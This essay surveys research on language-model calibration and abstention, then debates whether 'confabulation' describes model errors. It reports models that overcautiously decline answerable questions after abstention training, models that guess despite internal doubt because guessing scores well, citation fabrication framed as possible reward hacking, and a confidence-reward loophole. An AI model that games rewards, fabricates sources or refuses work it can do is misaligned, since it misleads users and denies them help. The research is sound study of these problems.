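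GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it, according to OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which training on instructions and human preferences harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Human preferences usually enter training through a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a reply. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct.

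Training with rewards for checkable answers has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more overconfident during this training. They were already overconfident in mathematics before it, with an average gap of more than 0.3 between confidence and accuracy. The good calibration that GPT-4 once had on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't extend to every model and task.

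A poorly calibrated model's confidence may still separate right answers from wrong ones, as the heedless respondent's did.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the pretrained ones.

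These results fit the incentive argument, but they don't establish it. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting, and it didn't. He accepts that the post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, including requests for sources they don't have. He says that finding out whether the reward is responsible requires changing it during training.

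### Changing only the stated scoring

Changing the instructions is easier and leaves the model and its knowledge unchanged. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess if unsure. Its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% and right answers only from 16.0% to 21.8%.

GPT-5-mini had evidently been choosing well which questions to skip. When no scoring was stated, about 43% of its answers were right. If it answered those questions much the same way the second time, only about 9% of its additional answers were right. So it had a useful signal of when it was likely to be wrong, but one sentence was enough to make it guess anyway.

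Kalai and colleagues also tested whether instructions could discourage guessing in four larger models. They gave partial credit for abstaining, then converted the results to equivalent scores with penalties for wrong answers. The scores below are the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. In the last column, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed.

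| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the four models how they would be scored helped all of them, so their false answers were partly a failure of control. But they still guessed too much when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. Each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question when the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 and the agreement check was not used.

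The agreement check shows that information about likely errors was available but unused. When no scoring was stated, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this improvement.

### Changing only the reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment Naboulsi calls for. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with reinforcement learning. For each question, the method samples a group of replies and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention.

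Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the two-way reward both score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward the abstention scores 0 and the average is −0.5, so the abstention becomes more likely and the wrong answer less likely. If most replies in a group are right, the average is above 0, and abstaining becomes less likely.

Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested them on three others as well. These are the percentages for Llama when it had no documents to consult (right / wrong):

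| Questions | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 | 42.8 / 57.2 | 38.7 / 16.3 |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 | 47.4 / 52.6 | 43.8 / 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 33.2 / 18.9 |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 | 16.4 / 83.6 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention. The three-way reward greatly reduced wrong answers, but it also produced 4 to 8 percentage points fewer right answers than the two-way reward. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, it produced half as many. The share of right answers was only slightly lower than the untrained model's.

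The benefit also carried over to school mathematics, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. An older method, R-Tuning, did much worse. It trains a model to copy the reply "I don't know" for questions it has failed in all 256 attempts. After this training, Llama abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems, although it had solved 83.0% of them before, so it was declining many problems it had been able to solve.

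Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If an abstention earns *r* points and an answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has the higher expected score when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, so the best threshold for answering is *p* = (1 + *r*)/2. The results are for Llama on CRAG, this time with documents to consult.

| Reward for abstaining | Best threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
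|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of right ones. Raising it further removed more right answers than wrong ones. We would expect this pattern if a higher reward raises the confidence needed to answer, and confidence is an imperfect signal of correctness. The answers with the lowest confidence are dropped first, and they are mostly wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

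### When training goes too far

Training with such rewards can also make a model abstain on nearly everything. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens early in training, when many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores highest. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse a simplified version mathematically. If *a* is the probability of answering, the effects of the reward and of the usual safeguard that keeps a model close to its original behaviour are both proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5, but about 0.01 when *a* is 0.01. Neither therefore does much to restore answering in a model that has almost stopped. Meanwhile, the model's average score rises from below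 0 towards 0, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a small model in their experiments stopped answering questions it could still solve. Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse like this, so the method risks this collapse but does not always cause it.

Che and colleagues recommend separating monitoring from control. The model always answers and reports a confidence *c*. Its score is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.6 scores 0.76 on average and reporting 0.9 scores 0.67, so honest reports score best. Developers apply a confidence threshold only once the model is in use, and can choose a different one for each purpose.

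This reward has a loophole, because an answer that is certain to be wrong earns a full point if the model reports a confidence of 0. Che and colleagues therefore added a reward for correctness, and found that coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved. The balance between the two rewards matters, because *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards of this type reduced accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

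### A better signal, or better use of it?

Training changes the model, so fewer false answers after training don't prove that the model already had a good signal of doubt and wasn't using it. Wei and colleagues attribute their results to the model getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. That is possible, because the reward depends on an answer key and could teach a model which questions it tends to get wrong.

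To test whether training improves a model's signal of doubt or its use of that signal, researchers could make the model answer every question before and after training. They would then measure how well its internal activity separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC. If AUROC stayed the same while the model abstained more selectively, training would have improved control. If AUROC rose, training would have improved the signal. Researchers should also have the untrained model answer the same number of questions as the trained model, choosing those on which its signal was highest. If it then did as well as the trained model, the original signal would have been good enough to support that performance.

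A rough estimate from the published figures assumes that the two trained versions of Llama could answer the same questions correctly, and that confidence follows the normal distributions used earlier for GPT-4o. The version with the three-way reward would then need a signal with an AUROC of about 0.91 on CRAG, the training set, and 0.73 to 0.84 on the other three datasets to choose when to answer as well as it did. Probes on a similar Llama model without this training reached 0.93 for errors where the model had recalled little about the subject and 0.69 for errors based on a false association. A signal of roughly the required quality may therefore have existed before the training, but the probes were tested on different questions and the estimate is sensitive to the first assumption.

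Wei and colleagues' tests of Llama before training support the same conclusion. When they sampled several replies and took the most common one, wrong answers fell and abstentions rose as the number of samples grew. Ordinary training for accuracy almost eliminated these abstentions.

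## Is "confabulation" the right name for what language models do?

Some physicians and computer scientists prefer to call a language model's false answers confabulations rather than hallucinations. But "confabulation" implies that a check on memory has failed, as it usually has in confabulating patients. A model that registers uncertainty and guesses anyway has a different fault, which the term could hide.

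### Hirstein's definition

Confabulations are traditionally defined as false reports about memories. In *Introduction: What is confabulation?*, the philosopher William Hirstein criticizes every part of this definition. Suppose a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome names the wrong day four times, then happens to say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday. His last answer is true, but it comes from the same disorder as the others. Researchers have also used the word when patients add features to drawings, and when blind patients insist that they can see.

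Hirstein proposes that someone, whom he calls Jan, confabulates if she meets six conditions:

1. She claims that something is so.
2. She believes it.
3. Her thought is ill-grounded.
4. She does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. She should know that it is.
6. She is confident of it.

On his account, a patient confabulates only when two systems fail. Memory or perception produces a flawed thought, and executive processes fail to reject it. Patients with damage only to the hippocampus or nearby areas freely admit that they can't remember, because their frontal lobes still work.

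A language model easily meets some of these conditions. Hirstein counts even pointing and drawing as claims, so a written answer should qualify. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai were certainly ill-grounded. They also sounded confident, though a model can word an answer confidently even when it gave that answer a low probability. The patients Hirstein describes are serenely certain, and a model's wording is poor evidence that it has any similar certainty.

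Researchers disagree about whether a model believes what it writes. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* denies that models have any beliefs about the world that could be mistaken. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein answer several such arguments, including one that a system trained only on text cannot understand statements about the world, but they don't consider the evidence decisive.

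The condition that Jan does not know her thought is ill-grounded bears on monitoring. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, thinks it is too weak. Jan might correctly believe that her thought is ill-grounded but lack good enough reasons for this belief to count as knowledge. She would then meet the condition despite her doubts. Bernecker would require that she also lack a justified belief that the thought is ill-grounded. If a reliable internal signal of doubt counts as something like a justified belief, his version excludes the heedless respondent from the hundred-question example, which had such a signal for its wrong answers but gave them anyway. The flat respondent, which had no such signal, could still count as confabulating.

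### Should a model know better?

Bernecker's main objection to the "should know" condition is that nobody can be obliged to know what they have no means of finding out. He cites a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, then said they had chosen it for its knit or sheerness. They had no access to the real cause, so Bernecker denies that they should have known it. The hypnotised people in another experiment couldn't have known better either. They received the suggestion that one of their arms belonged to someone else, and when asked why they had picked things up with the other arm, some said that the first was stuck or paralysed.

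In his view, adding "under normal conditions" doesn't fix the definition, because ordinary people are often unable to detect their own biases. If Hirstein excludes those cases by calling them abnormal, "normal" comes to mean "not confabulating", and the definition is circular.

The objection is stronger for healthy people than for patients. A patient with frontal damage can't detect his errors either, so if "should" required a present ability, he wouldn't be confabulating. Hirstein's "should" means that properly working executive processes would have stopped the claim. A patient should know better in the sense that a damaged heart should pump. The shoppers have no damage, so either they aren't confabulating or the definition is too narrow.

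Models are more like the shoppers, because a model that guesses has not declined from a healthy state. Even so, a model sometimes has the means to know better. GPT-5, for example, could avoid most of its errors by checking whether two of its answers agreed. The small models that associated Barack Obama with Chicago may not have had such means, since they carried only a weak sign of that sort of mistake. Bernecker's objection would therefore excuse only some of a model's false answers, which makes "should know" a poor test of whether models in general confabulate.

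Bernecker replaces the whole definition with a causal one. To remember something, a person must have represented it before, and the present memory must depend on that earlier representation. He imagines Jane, whose depression makes her remember every friendly encounter as unfriendly. She seems to remember that Jennifer disliked her, and Jennifer really did. But Jane would have "remembered" this however Jennifer had behaved, so it isn't a memory. Invented birthdays fit this pattern well, since the model would presumably have produced the same dates whenever Kalai had been born. However, the causal definition describes how a false memory arises without explaining why the patient accepts it, when a healthy person could have the same false memory and reject it.

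Max Coltheart and Martha Turner's definition of confabulation, quoted in *Stranger than Fiction*, seems to fit language models well. They say someone confabulates if they don't know the answer to a question but give one instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive. The definition doesn't require confidence or a failed check, so it would also cover a quiz contestant who openly guesses. Meeting it therefore doesn't show whether models resemble patients in the way that matters here.

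### Reasons for changing the word

The usual argument against "hallucination" is that hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and language models perceive nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that the word wrongly implies consciousness. They prefer "confabulation", which they apply to incorrect details that are not recognised as incorrect, though they admit it is less familiar and less evocative. *Black Box Warning* (2023), on chatbots as advisers on infectious diseases, predicts that clinicians will recognise these errors better if they are called confabulations.

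Smith and colleagues also compare a language model and its human reviewer to the two halves of the brain. They write that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves the literal-minded and over-optimistic left hemisphere in control. In their analogy, a person who reviews the model's output would restore what the right hemisphere contributes. But lesion studies of memory patients link confabulation more to damage in the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes than to damage in the right hemisphere as a whole. And if "not recognised as incorrect" describes the model's internal activity as well as its prose, the phrase assumes that the model has no internal signal that its answer is wrong.

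Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, give two further reasons for using the word "confabulation". It is more considerate of people with mental illness and doesn't suggest malice, and healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct memories. The paper describes a model's confabulation as a tendency to turn incomplete information into a coherent story, which can be useful. To test this, the researchers used a classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how much replies in three collections of dialogue resembled stories.

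| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | people | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | people and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (the hallucinated ones) | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies were more story-like in all three datasets. But people had written the original FaithDial replies, and the difference was smallest in HaluEval, where a language model wrote all the hallucinated replies. The result is therefore better evidence about unsupported statements in conversation than about language models, and it doesn't show whether the writer noticed those statements.

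In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, the psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) would keep both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They find "hallucination" more fitting for speech-recognition programs such as Whisper, which sometimes produces words when the audio is silent. For chatbots they prefer "confabulation", except when a model repeats an error from its training data, in which case they consider it misinformed. They say that chatbots and confabulating patients behave similarly, chiefly in filling gaps and keeping a story coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

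One difference they name is that language models lack intrinsic monitoring of their own thinking, although they acknowledge that newer models have a rudimentary form of it. This understates the evidence of self-monitoring found inside models. Even the small Gemma models had features that distinguished known names from unknown ones and influenced whether the models answered.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025), in *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"*, a published dialogue with Claude, also favours "confabulation" but says the resemblance has nothing to do with memory disorders. He compares the models' behaviour instead to Capgras syndrome, in which patients believe an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and Cotard syndrome, in which patients may believe they are dead. A common explanation of Capgras syndrome is that a familiar face no longer feels familiar, and the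 patient explains this with a story. Harnad adds that patients feel the conflict when someone contradicts them and may become violent, whereas a model feels nothing and has been trained to apologise.

His comparison fits a model explaining its own behaviour more closely than it fits a model inventing a birthday, because the birthday doesn't explain anything odd. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly compares models' explanations with those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, since both can be plausible without reflecting the real cause. But a model could be bad at explaining its actions and still be good at judging whether it knows a fact.

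### One word, two technical meanings

Computer scientists who use "confabulation" disagree on what it covers. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to choose words. Their example is a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the word this way.

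Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the term for errors that persist under every rewording, instruction and setting they try. If the model answers correctly in any version, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the sentence about Moses and the Ark. Yarin Gal also helped to introduce semantic entropy.

| The model's answers to one question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
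|---|---|---|
| Various wrong answers, never the right one | confabulation | confabulation |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer every time, learned from bad data | not confabulation | confabulation |

Neither definition includes a failure of monitoring, and both differ from clinical usage. Patients' false answers can be stable or changeable. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication".

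Kim and colleagues put expressions of uncertainty in a separate category, and one of their results does concern monitoring. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions the models got wrong counted as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added an invitation to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of semantic illusions hardly changed.

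When invited to, these models admitted uncertainty at least once on most of the questions they could never answer. This is some evidence of a usable signal, but it is weaker than it looks, because a single admission under any version of a question changed the label, however many confident errors the model made on the other versions. The categories also don't show how often the same invitation made a model say "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

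### Arguments against the comparison

Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, and that none of these words helps us understand factual errors. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, notes that hallucinations in models have not so far corresponded to any mental state. If so, a model may have neither the false perception that "hallucination" implies nor the false belief that "confabulation" implies.

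Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world and only produces humanlike text. This is partly a claim about monitoring, and it is too strong as a general claim. Most of the questions GPT-5-mini skipped were ones it would have got wrong, so something related to correctness affected what it wrote. But "bullshit" is a better name than "confabulation" when a model registers doubt and guesses because guessing scores well.

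"Confabulation" is a reasonable description of how language models' errors look from outside, and it improves on "hallucination" because it doesn't imply perception. It explains the errors best when a false association resembles knowledge inside the model. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) find "confabulation" more accurate in general but list it with several other concepts from psychology, and they may be right that one borrowed word isn't enough. For example, when LLaMA-2 correctly described animals that feed on dead matter but invented an article as its source, they called the error "source amnesia".

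### Testing people and models together

Experiments that give people and models the same task could tell us more than a choice of words can, but they have barely begun. Šardi and Repovš (2025) propose one in a conference abstract, *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs*. They start from a standard memory experiment in which people study lists of related words, such as "bed" and "tired", and then often recall a related word that wasn't on the list, such as "sleep". They plan to test long-term memory instead, using ambiguous or misleading cues. They also plan to measure people's accuracy, response times and mental effort, and to give models parallel tasks. They predict that models will confabulate more when a prompt is vague. The abstract contains no results and doesn't mention testing patients.

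In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models* (2026), Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts designed to make it confabulate. Three cognitive science students judged 608 replies and classed 359 (59%) as confabulatory. That rate reflects the choice of prompts and doesn't measure how often the model errs in ordinary use. Agreement between individual judges was moderate (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The study is part of a larger Slovenian project, listed by the research agency ARIS, that aims to compare AI confabulations with human cognition, but it did not test people on the same prompts.

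*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses false answers from people to test programs that detect hallucinations. Non-experts answer questions from memory, which the paper calls provoked confabulation, a clinical term. But healthy people who have to answer may know that they are guessing, so their answers resemble a patient's in content without showing the same failure.

A more useful experiment would give the two-stage test that Koriat and Goldsmith used with their students to confabulating patients, patients with similar brain damage who don't confabulate, and several models.

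### Where the cases differ

Confabulating patients fail most often on questions about their own lives, and models have no personal past to be asked about. This difference matters for monitoring. Hirstein suggests that people may have separate monitoring abilities, each covering only some of their thoughts. If so, a patient's failure to check a memory of yesterday may have no counterpart in a model answering questions about Arkansas law. The fairest comparison is with the experiment by Hebscher and colleagues, who tested patients' monitoring and control on general knowledge questions, although patients make few of their errors on such questions.

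Patients have also lost an ability they once had. A model may never have acquired it, as with GPT-2 XL, or training may have taught the model not to use it, as with the Llama model rewarded only for right answers. As a measure of monitoring, AUROC means the same thing whether a signal was lost or never existed, but the difference affects what we can expect from treatment. Changing a reward may be enough to make a model use a signal it already has, while nobody can retrain a damaged frontal lobe that directly.

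Some patients persistently act on their false beliefs, which is good evidence of conviction. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday on each attempt, which hardly suggests conviction. This difference matters for monitoring because actions can show whether there is doubt when words don't. The closest equivalents for models are experiments in which they place bets or decide whether to search for an answer. In those experiments, their actions matched their confidence only moderately well.

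Whether language models believe or feel anything determines whether they can be sincere, as Hirstein's definition requires, and whether they can literally have a feeling of rightness. This question matters much less for monitoring. Researchers can measure whether an internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and whether changing that signal changes the decision to answer, without knowing whether the model believes what it writes.
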